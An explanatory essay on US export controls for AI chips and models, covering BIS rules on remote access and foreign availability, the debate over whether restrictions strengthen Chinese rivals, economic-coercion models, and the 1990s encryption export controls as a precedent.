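# Restricting AI Exports: National Security and the Risk of Sending Buyers to Other Suppliers

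## What AI export restrictions cover and how they work

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or to foreign persons, without a government licence. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that train and run advanced AI, and in 2025 and 2026 it tried to extend them to AI models. The main target is China. American officials want to keep the most capable systems from its armed forces and intelligence services.

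AI is also sold all over the world. A customer who loses access to one supplier, or expects to, can look for another or build a substitute. Whether a control protects the country that imposes it, or mainly drives customers away from that country's companies, depends a good deal on what the control covers and who else sells the same thing. Most of the examples are American because American companies supply most of what governments now restrict.

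### Who supplies each layer

An AI service needs chips, data centres, models and applications, which the industry calls the AI stack. The chips come from a long supply chain, and a government has more control over some parts of it than others.

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models. Nvidia leads, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which designs the Ascend line. The US government has the most control over chip design, because most designers are subject to American law.

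Most of the American chip designers own no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of their chips, and the fast memory beside each processor comes largely from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. The United States has no territorial authority over factories in Taiwan or South Korea, but they depend on American software and machines, and American law uses that dependence as a basis for controlling what they export.

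Chipmaking machines come mainly from a handful of firms in three countries. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Unless the Dutch and Japanese governments adopt similar controls, buyers cut off by American ones can still turn to suppliers in those countries. China also has its own toolmakers.

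Most users rent computing capacity, the amount of calculation that a set of chips can perform, from cloud companies instead of owning chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest of these companies, and Alibaba and Huawei sell the same service from China. Many smaller firms buy American chips and rent them out from places where electricity and land are cheap. Customers can therefore use chips in another country without taking possession of them, which is called remote access. For years, American export law hardly restricted it.

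Export restrictions can also apply to trained models. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the network, so a government can order them to cut off a customer. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone may download. A licence requirement cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied, and the US government cannot control whether a Chinese company publishes its weights.

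### The statute and its instruments

The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives broad powers to the president and the secretary of commerce. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

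BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Other departments, including Defense and State, take part in licensing decisions, and Congress asked for an answer within about 30 days. BIS announces in advance how it will judge each kind of application. It weighs some case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, as in a Federal Register (2026) rule on AI chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Under the act (U.S. Code, 2021), a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

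Congress defined "export" to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents and certain protected groups, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. It mainly burdens universities, laboratories and technology firms with foreign staff.

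BIS can also restrict a single company's exports without writing a public rule, because the act lets it notify firms "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, with no public draft or comment period. BIS has used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) says the Commerce Department letter that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 was probably another.

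The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to some goods made abroad. It covers an item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes out of a plant whose "major component" is such a product. BIS counts any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a major component. Since hardly any advanced chip factory runs without American tools, the rule gives the United States jurisdiction over chips that never enter the country.

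### One sale, step by step

A hypothetical sale shows where these instruments apply. An American company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and the designer sells 2,000 units to a data-centre company in Norway, which rents them out. The chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,000. TPP is BIS's measure of computing power, and is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

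The chip is subject to US jurisdiction even though it is made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule applies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it revised the regulations in November 2026. Jurisdiction alone does not create a licence requirement, though, and a sale to a Norwegian-owned company in Norway needs no licence. The same sale to a Brazilian or Thai company in its own country would need one, because BIS now requires licences for those two countries and three others. A sale to a Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company would also need one. BIS repeated in May 2026 that the requirement follows the parent's headquarters, wherever the buyer is. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) traces this position back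 to 2023.

Now the Norwegian company rents its chips to a Chinese AI developer. The chips stay where they are, and the developer receives only the results of calculations. Until November 2026 the rental needed no licence. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

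The November rule narrows that position. A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another place under an American arms embargo. For the invented chip, the threshold is 600 units (12,000,000 ÷ 20,000). Renting 500 to the Chinese developer stays below it, provided that the company renting them out does not serve other such customers from the same site or a linked one.

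The case is harder if the Norwegian company had only European tenants when it bought the chips and the Chinese developer arrived a year later, because the seller knew nothing and did nothing wrong. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the data centre's owner or operator must then obtain a licence itself. This has a basis in statute. Congress defined an "in-country transfer" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so a transfer can take place while the chip stays in its rack. But the company is foreign, and BIS spent more than a decade telling the industry that renting out capacity fell outside the rules. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's current claims about earlier deployments as contestable. BIS's practical power over the Norwegian company may come less from its legal theory than from its ability to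 refuse the next shipment of chips.

Suppose, finally, that the developer trains a model in Norway and sends the weights to China. BIS has no entry for model weights on its control list. It created one for the strongest closed models in January 2025, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), but never enforced the rule and has now formally deleted the entry.

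The legal basis for restrictions is most doubtful when no chip is sold and a user abroad queries a model on an American server. Rozenshtein thinks it "far from clear" that this is an export at all. The weights never leave the server, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its members also saw a gap. The government has a better argument for blocking particular answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. To justify blocking every foreign user, officials would have to show that the company's filters cannot stop such answers.

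### Foreign availability as a legal test

Export lawyers use the term "foreign availability" when a buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier that a control does not reach, so the control achieves little. Congress addressed this problem in several parts of the 2018 act. The act's statement of policy says that controls "applied unilaterally to items widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective". Officials may use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and they must keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership, which in Congress's view requires firms that are "competitive in global markets".

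When agencies identify emerging technologies to control, they must consider how far foreign countries have developed them, how a control would affect their development in the United States, and how well it would limit their spread. The Commerce Department must also have a process for judging whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and plentiful enough to make a control ineffective, with "a mechanism to address that disparity". Congress did not define the mechanism, and it did not forbid controls on items that foreign suppliers also sell. Officials must consider foreign availability, but they decide how much weight to give it.

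BIS has a far more exact procedure on its books, but it dates from an older law. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, as it stood in June 2026, still cites the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018. A company that wants a control lifted submits evidence, such as foreign catalogues, sales receipts or eyewitness accounts of a machine at work. BIS then asks whether the item meets four criteria:

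- it is "available-in-fact", so that the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country;
- the source is not American;
- the quantity is sufficient to defeat the control;
- the quality is comparable in function, performance, service life and similar respects.

The secretary of commerce has four months from the start of the assessment to decide whether the item is available from a foreign supplier. If it is, BIS drops the national security control or grants the disputed licence, unless the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months and can be extended by twelve, while the government negotiates with the supplier's government to end the foreign supply. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control. Unlike this older procedure, the 2018 act does not force the government to either end the foreign supply or lift the control.

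Companies have hardly used the foreign availability procedure in recent decades. Its text still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, among the "controlled countries" alongside Russia and China. The one modern case concerned plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into silicon wafers. In July 2014 the industry association SEMI told BIS that Chinese factories could already buy comparable machines at home. BIS officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese tool, and in February 2015 the under secretary announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the control was ineffective. The government then proposed removing the item from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the list through which 41 states coordinate such controls. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015), which follows SEMI's own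 account closely, calls it the first such assessment in more than 20 years. It credits the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, which had an interest in showing that Chinese alternatives existed, with helping to prove the case.

An AI chip company probably could not repeat this. The procedure applies only to items that BIS controls for "national security" reasons, and BIS placed its licence requirement for AI chips under "regional stability". Even if the procedure did apply, the result would depend heavily on what counts as a sufficient quantity. For a country such as China, the old test is whether foreign supply meets its *military* needs. Huawei might meet those needs while leaving most Chinese commercial demand unmet. American officials would answer that large commercial models can also support weapons design and cyber operations, so the relevant quantity is all the computing capacity China could use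 to train them.

### Two aims in the same documents

Official policy under both parties shows a tension between denying AI and selling it. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, now mainly of historical interest, aimed to strengthen the American AI industry with foreign talent and large computing facilities, and to protect it from foreign spies. The conflict is sharper in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House recommended exporting the full American AI stack to allies and partners, and warned that countries unable to get it would turn to rivals. In the same chapter, on international policy, it called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including ways to verify chips' locations, and for new controls on the components of chipmaking machines.

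BIS (2026) combined the aims again when it announced its November rule on remote access, writing that the United States wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology" by legitimate businesses and also to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten its security. BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, now promotes sales too. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the administration's official term for AI) presents a new Commerce office as the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI. One part of the department may now try to win a data-centre company in Brazil as a customer while another decides whether the company can have the chips.

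## The argument that restriction helps rivals, and the reply

Critics of broad export controls argue that restricting AI sales helps foreign competitors. They may mean that the restricted country builds its own industry faster, that other countries buy from the competitor, that other countries build their own AI or adopt freely downloadable models, or that the restricting country's companies lose income they would have spent on research. Each claim depends on different reasoning, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others, though people often treat the four as one.

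### How a restriction could strengthen a competitor

The most common claim is that controls help the restricted country's own chipmakers. Before the controls, a Chinese cloud company had little reason to buy an AI chip from Huawei, because Nvidia's chips were faster and most AI programmers already knew CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. When the United States blocks Nvidia's sales, Huawei gains customers without having to offer a better product. Their orders pay for more factory capacity, engineers learn from the faults that customers report, and programmers adapt their software to Huawei's chips because they have no others. The next chip is then cheaper to make and easier to use. If this goes on long enough, the United States loses both the sales and the ability to threaten a cutoff.

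Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. "Export control was a failure," he said in May 2025, when Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Nvidia would profit if the government agreed, but researchers who don't sell chips make the same argument. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage caused by U.S. restrictions makes investing in Chinese chips more profitable, and recommends selling China capable chips but not the best ones.

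Developers can also learn to manage with fewer chips when supply is scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model that nearly matched American models at a much lower cost. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data, and treats it as a predictable response to the controls.

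The argument extends to other countries' purchases, because a competitor that has grown large at home can also sell abroad. Brookings points out that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips came close to American ones in quality, a company there might prefer to buy everything from Huawei. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang emphasized software. He estimated that about half of the world's AI developers are in China, and said they release many of the best open models. If they tune those models to Huawei's chips, a customer in India or the Gulf who downloads one will get the best performance on Huawei's hardware.

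American rules can also drive these buyers away directly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this point in spring 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to cap chip sales to about 120 countries. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* adds that frequent rule changes also do damage, because customers cannot plan around a supplier whose government may change the rules again.

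Some governments may conclude that they should not depend on any foreign supplier. They can pay for their own data centres and models, or adopt an open-weight model, which no government can take back, so an American company can lose their business even if no competitor wins it. Chatham House argues that American unpredictability gives even friendly states reason to be careful about "outsourcing security guarantees to an AI stack they do not control", and sees the growth of sovereign AI (national systems that no foreign government can switch off) as a result. A country that has never lost access itself may still act out of fear after seeing it happen to another.

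The claim about research income is that designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so a larger market pays for more research. ITIF thinks the American market alone is too small to support a globally competitive technology company. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the chip controls, cites Federal Reserve economists' estimates of losses at American companies that supplied firms under export controls since 2010. On average, these suppliers lost about $1 billion in market value, 8.9% of revenue and 7.3% of their employees. The estimates cover many technologies besides AI chips, and the fall in market value reflects what investors expected when a control came into force, which may differ from the eventual loss.

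### The reply: chips, motives and time

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei has plenty of customers and too few chips. American rules bar it from the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips, and controls on chipmaking machines hold SMIC, its main Chinese manufacturer, at a generation of technology that Nvidia last used in 2020. Fast memory is also scarce. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), McGuire estimates that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. If he is right, the "guaranteed demand" at the centre of the critics' argument does little for Huawei, at least until it can build more factories, because it already has more orders than it can fill.

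In the interview with Patel, Huang said that China has abundant electricity and can connect larger numbers of older chips, so an inferior chip is a smaller handicap there than in the United States. McGuire replies that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Both may be right, because China could assemble enough chips for a few very large projects and still be unable to supply its whole economy, let alone foreign customers.

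The reply therefore depends heavily on the controls on chipmaking machines, which some of the critics support. ITIF opposes broad chip bans but wants to keep the joint restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands on advanced tools, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society and a business consultancy, would loosen these controls as well. His *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* argues that every Chinese factory without access to American tools becomes a testing ground for Chinese toolmakers, and that memory factories, which need less advanced lithography, are already helping them improve. If so, the controls are hastening the end of the machine shortage that limits Huawei today.

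Defenders of export controls also deny that these policies created China's ambitions. A 2026 reply to Triolo, also from the Asia Society, notes that China has pursued self-sufficiency in semiconductors since 2014 and has wasted billions on it. ITIF's figures for China's national chip fund fit both accounts. The government raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, well before the AI chip controls, but it raised more as restrictions tightened, with 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Nobody can observe how much Beijing would have spent without the restrictions.

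Beijing has also protected young industries when foreigners were eager to sell. In the early 2000s it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic card payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, caught up. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) uses this history to explain why Chinese authorities had not let companies buy the Nvidia chips that Washington approved in December 2025. Its other explanation is that the United States had already banned one approved chip and might do so again. If Beijing refused because it distrusts American supply, earlier restrictions caused the loss, but if it wanted a national champion anyway, Nvidia would have lost most of the market under any American policy. McGuire read an earlier refusal differently, as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips.

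Sales to China would also help the buyer at once, whereas the benefits Huang describes take years. According to the Asia Society reply, a company that wants to serve customers around the world needs a large supply of decent chips more than it needs the newest ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu capped new registrations for its coding product at 20% of the previous daily number because demand overwhelmed its servers. More Nvidia chips would let such companies compete with American ones abroad and would free Huawei's chips for export. On this view, selling chips to China, rather than restricting them, brings Chinese AI to third countries. McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China owned by a Chinese company, and attributed this to the chip shortage in China.

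This part of the reply is weaker for open-weight models. A foreign cloud company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own chips, so the developer's lack of servers does not limit how many people abroad use it. But the reply is strong on hardware. A government that builds its own data centre to escape American control will probably fill it with American-designed chips, because no other supplier sells enough chips.

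As for research income, McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot sell in China to someone else and loses little. The makers of chipmaking machines don't have as many other customers waiting. The claim about lost income is therefore most convincing for these toolmakers, whose sales the defenders of controls most want to restrict.

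### What a lead is worth

Much of the disagreement is about time. Patel pressed Huang on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Patel argued that Anthropic developed this ability before any Chinese company because American companies have far more computing capacity, and that this lead could give others time to repair their software before a general release. He added that a rival with the same model would be less dangerous if it could run a thousand copies instead of a million. Huang replied that China already has enough computing capacity for whatever Patel feared, and that the way to prevent misuse is to talk to Chinese researchers and their government. Patel answered that there is no threshold, since any additional capacity trains a better model or runs more copies of it.

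Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the strategic case for export controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. If it could not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because the systems would help to build better systems. Amodei regarded DeepSeek's efficiency as ordinary progress. He argued that companies spend such savings on training stronger models, so those with more chips stay ahead.

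Anthropic repeated the case in 2026 and described two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived. It says that Chinese developers are talented, and that they stay close to American models partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls and by using "distillation", training a model on another model's answers, to extract American companies' innovations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the controls limit its Chinese competitors.

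People who expect slower AI progress draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* weighs the lead that controls preserve against the damage to American dominance of world markets, and finds a case for loosening them if very advanced AI is further off. The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a real conflict. For someone who shares this view, a control that delays China by two years but loses the United States its largest foreign market is not worthwhile, while for Amodei two years might be enough. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position. It concludes that controls can at best slow and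 disrupt China's efforts, and only if the government prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC.

Huang and Patel also disagreed about how strongly software ties a customer to a supplier. Huang said that computing is unlike cars, where a buyer can change brands overnight, and pointed to the long lives of the x86 and ARM processor families. Patel answered that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from three suppliers, and that selling iPhones and Teslas in China did not prevent Chinese companies from overtaking them there. Software ties help Huang's case less than they seem to. If switching is easy, selling chips to China wins no lasting loyalty, but losing the market for a few years does little permanent harm either. If switching is hard, both American companies and Chinese developers lose a great deal when those developers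 leave CUDA. Neither side can assume easy switching in one part of its argument and hard switching in another.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate which facts matter. A buyer wants 100 units of computing capacity a year and has so far bought them from a foreign supplier. In year 0, the supplier's government stops the sales. A local competitor can make 20 units a year at half the quality, or 10 effective units.

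To illustrate Huang's argument, suppose that guaranteed demand lets the competitor's output grow by 60% a year. After *n* years it makes 10 × 1.6ⁿ effective units, enough to cover the buyer's whole need by year 5. If sales had stayed open, the competitor would have had fewer customers and might have grown by 30% a year. At that rate it would have made only 37 units in year 5, and the foreign supplier could still have sold the buyer the other 63.

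Now suppose a shortage of chipmaking machines limits the competitor's output, because other governments control those machines as well. Its output grows by 30% a year whether or not it has guaranteed customers, and it does not cover the buyer's need until year 9, as McGuire's argument would suggest.

| Year | Effective units at 60% growth | Effective units at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
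| 2 | 26 | 17 |
| 4 | 66 | 29 |
| 5 | 105 | 37 |
| 8 | over 400 | 82 |
| 9 | over 600 | 106 |

The restriction also leaves the buyer short of supply before the competitor catches up. With 60% growth, the buyer gets about 158 of the 500 units it wanted in years 0 to 4. With 30% growth, it gets about 320 of the 900 it wanted in years 0 to 8. A defender of the restriction would say that its whole purpose is to cause this shortfall. With 60% growth, whether the shortfall is worth losing the market in year 5 depends on what the buyer would have done with the missing 342 units.

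The result changes considerably if the buyer's government guarantees the competitor customers whether or not exports are restricted, as China's did for UnionPay. The competitor then grows 60% a year even with open sales, and selling earns the foreign supplier a few more years of income but doesn't save its market. It also changes considerably if the buyer's need grows. If that need rises 40% a year, a competitor growing at 60% doesn't catch up until year 18, and one growing at 30% never does. McGuire believes China is in something like this position, with demand for computing capacity rising faster than its factories can increase supply.

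The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the competitor is short of customers or of machines, what the buyer's government would do anyway, and how fast demand grows. People can measure some of this, but they have to guess what would have happened under the other policy.

### Leverage, and how states escape it

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, give a more general account of why restrictions work and why they lose their effect. They observe that global networks tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs suitable domestic institutions. The United States could cut banks out of the international payment system, for example, but it had no comparable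 legal means of cutting countries off from the internet.

AI chips fit this description well, because most of the designs are American and BIS already has jurisdiction over what Taiwanese factories make from them. But the two effects can work against each other. Triolo complains that when the controls forced American companies to withdraw their staff from Chinese chip factories, the industry lost much of what it knew about those factories' work.

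Farrell and Newman expect the targets, and states that fear becoming targets, to isolate themselves, look for other suppliers or turn their own hubs against the sender. They cite the American decision to exclude the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from global supply chains, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. This gives some support to the claim that restriction speeds up a rival's progress. In April 2025 China used a chokepoint of its own when it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, which American manufacturers need for products including missile guidance systems.

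*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) puts the same idea into a formal model. A dominant state, or hegemon, supplies an input that other countries want, and a foreign company must accept the hegemon's demands or lose the input. If the company's profit is *V*₁ with the input and *V*₀ without it, it will comply as long as the demands cost it no more than *V*₁ − *V*₀, so this difference is the hegemon's power. The hegemon wants to make the alternatives to its input worse, while foreign governments want to improve them, which they can do by subsidising a domestic supplier or limiting the use of the foreign one.

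The input in their main example is a payment system, which becomes more useful as more countries join it. Each country that leaves makes the system a little worse for the rest, and no government takes this into account. In the simplest version, all the countries cut themselves off from the hegemon, and all of them would have been better off without the coercion and the defences against it. The hegemon can avoid this by committing in advance to limit its demands. Other countries then have less reason to leave, and the hegemon keeps more power than it would have without the commitment.

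In their model, power also rises steeply as the hegemon approaches complete control of an input. A standard formula from the same family shows why. If a buyer loses an input that took a share *w* of its spending, the same budget buys (1 − *w*)^(1/(*s* − 1)) of what it did before, where *s* measures how easily the buyer can replace one input with another. With *s* = 5, reducing the share from 95% to 85% lowers the loss of purchasing power from about 53% to 38%, while reducing it from 50% to 40% lowers the loss only from about 16% to 12%. So a country that depends almost entirely on American chips could become much safer with a modest second source. The same result gives the United States a reason not to use its leverage so often that everyone looks for one.

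In the model, foreign governments can always produce some home alternative. This is reasonable for payment systems, because any country can write payment software, but few countries can build a factory for advanced AI chips. The model therefore explains why states would want to escape dependence on a foreign supplier better than it explains whether they can.

The hegemon's choice of target also matters. In a follow-up paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) find that pressing private companies lets a hegemon exploit the difference between what a demand costs the company and what it is worth to the hegemon. For instance, a data-centre owner may lose very little by turning away one Chinese tenant, while Washington highly values the refusal. A hegemon that presses a government instead gives up some of this advantage but can reach companies it cannot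 influence directly.

### The cost to allies

Farrell and Newman thought that American power over these networks would be most at risk if allies defected, since European allies either control important hubs or could build alternatives. In AI the allies that matter most are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the controls cost them money. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes the controversy in Tokyo in 2023, when the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Japanese toolmakers relied heavily on Chinese customers, and some politicians feared retaliation from Beijing. Park argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants the cooperation to last. Washington's indecision makes cooperation harder to sustain, because a Japanese company will be reluctant to give up Chinese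 sales while Nvidia negotiates to keep its own.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own memory factories in China and need American permission to bring in new tools. Triolo argues that the controls kept the two companies from expanding just as AI data centres pushed demand for memory to record levels. He would lift the controls on memory altogether.

Allies can also profit when they do not adopt American controls. According to the Internet Governance Project, China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, while the American share fell from 23% to 9% over ten years and Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore supplied most of the increase. These figures somewhat overstate the switch, because American toolmakers also have factories in Singapore, and the decline began before the AI controls. Still, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan acknowledged the problem and proposed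 pressing allies to adopt the controls instead of "backfilling", or selling what American companies no longer may. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, wrote in 2026 that the administration had not yet done so.

### Questions to put to each case

How much a country buys from a supplier is a poor guide to how much it depends on that supplier. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recalls an older definition, on which dependence comes down to how well a country could find substitutes if the trade stopped, and notes that nearly all later empirical work measured trade flows instead. For AI exports the definition leads to four questions:

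- Did a substitute exist when the restriction came into force, and was it good enough for what buyers wanted to do?
- Could somebody supply it in volume? A model file can reach every buyer in a day, whereas a chip needs a factory, machines and memory.
- How costly was switching, in money, time and rewritten software?
- Did buyers expect further restrictions? If they did, they may have paid for an inferior substitute as insurance, and they may not return when the restriction ends.

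BIS's old foreign availability procedure covers roughly the first two but leaves out buyers' expectations, which may explain why customers sometimes leave a supplier whose product is still the best available.

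## Two earlier cases: encryption software and commercial satellites

Before AI, the United States twice controlled exports of a widely used civilian technology as if it were a weapon, then loosened the controls. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption software, and from 1999 to 2014 it required arms licences to export ordinary communications satellites. Foreign companies offered substitutes in both cases. Researchers and officials tried to count the substitutes and the lost sales, although several of the estimates come from people with a stake in the debate.

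### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the most advanced methods were secret and mainly served armed forces, diplomats and intelligence services. The State Department controlled encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for weapons, and continued to do so after banks and software companies began to need encryption too.

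The government wanted to protect the National Security Agency's (NSA) ability to read foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), based on questioning of senior officials, identified two aims of the export controls. Officials expected encryption to eventually deprive them of much of their intelligence whatever they did, and they wanted to delay that loss. They also wanted the information and influence they gained by requiring companies to show the government any encryption product before exporting it.

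The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, because an attacker can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry that companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's easier rules. Stronger products generally needed a State Department licence, though the government exempted those built for banking and usually gave licences to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

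Researchers soon showed how little protection a 40-bit key gave. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to read an order encrypted by Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and could have tried every possible key in 15 days. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government had adopted in the 1970s, has a 56-bit key and therefore 65,536 times as many possibilities. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all.

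The limit also affected Americans, who could legally buy encryption of any strength. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States, but limited the version on its website to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Downloading was more convenient, so most American users had the weak version. Developing a second version cost companies relatively little, but marketing and supporting it cost much more. Many preferred to sell one product that would pass export review.

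### Counting foreign encryption products

Supporters could point to evidence that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. Much of the traffic that American agencies intercepted was still unencrypted in 1996. Few foreign companies offered what most customers wanted, an ordinary office program or browser with encryption built in, and a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software of this kind. The committee agreed that the controls had this effect but could not say how large it was, because few Americans used encryption either, even though its use in the United States was unrestricted.

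The agencies expected to lose this unencrypted traffic if strong encryption spread. Outsiders could not judge how valuable it was, since some of the reasons for refusing licences were secret. The major powers already wrote their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect, so the intelligence the agencies stood to lose came mostly from less capable targets.

Opponents relied on a count of foreign products that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began in April 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated it in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new entries by searching the web. They listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December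 1997. At least 167 used algorithms with longer keys than DES.

This shows that strong encryption was easy to find abroad, but it is weaker evidence of how many good substitutes buyers had. Only about a fifth of the products definitely used the stronger algorithms, and some of the growth may reflect better searching. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. Some of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold security software. They had bought or downloaded a number of the foreign products and judged them, on average, about as good as American ones.

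The National Research Council committee had taken a more sceptical view of an earlier version of the list. Trusted Information Systems had a brochure for every product but physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them. Even the brochures revealed serious faults, such as a British program that accepted single-character keys and an Israeli one with a vendor-supplied "super-password". But the committee had no reason to think that specialised American security products were better.

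Some foreign companies profited from the gap. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to internet banking, because the encryption in the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft could export was too weak. A government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but the company had used it to enter the wider electronic commerce market. Brokat's customers kept their American browsers, however, and its software replaced only the encryption that the United States restricted.

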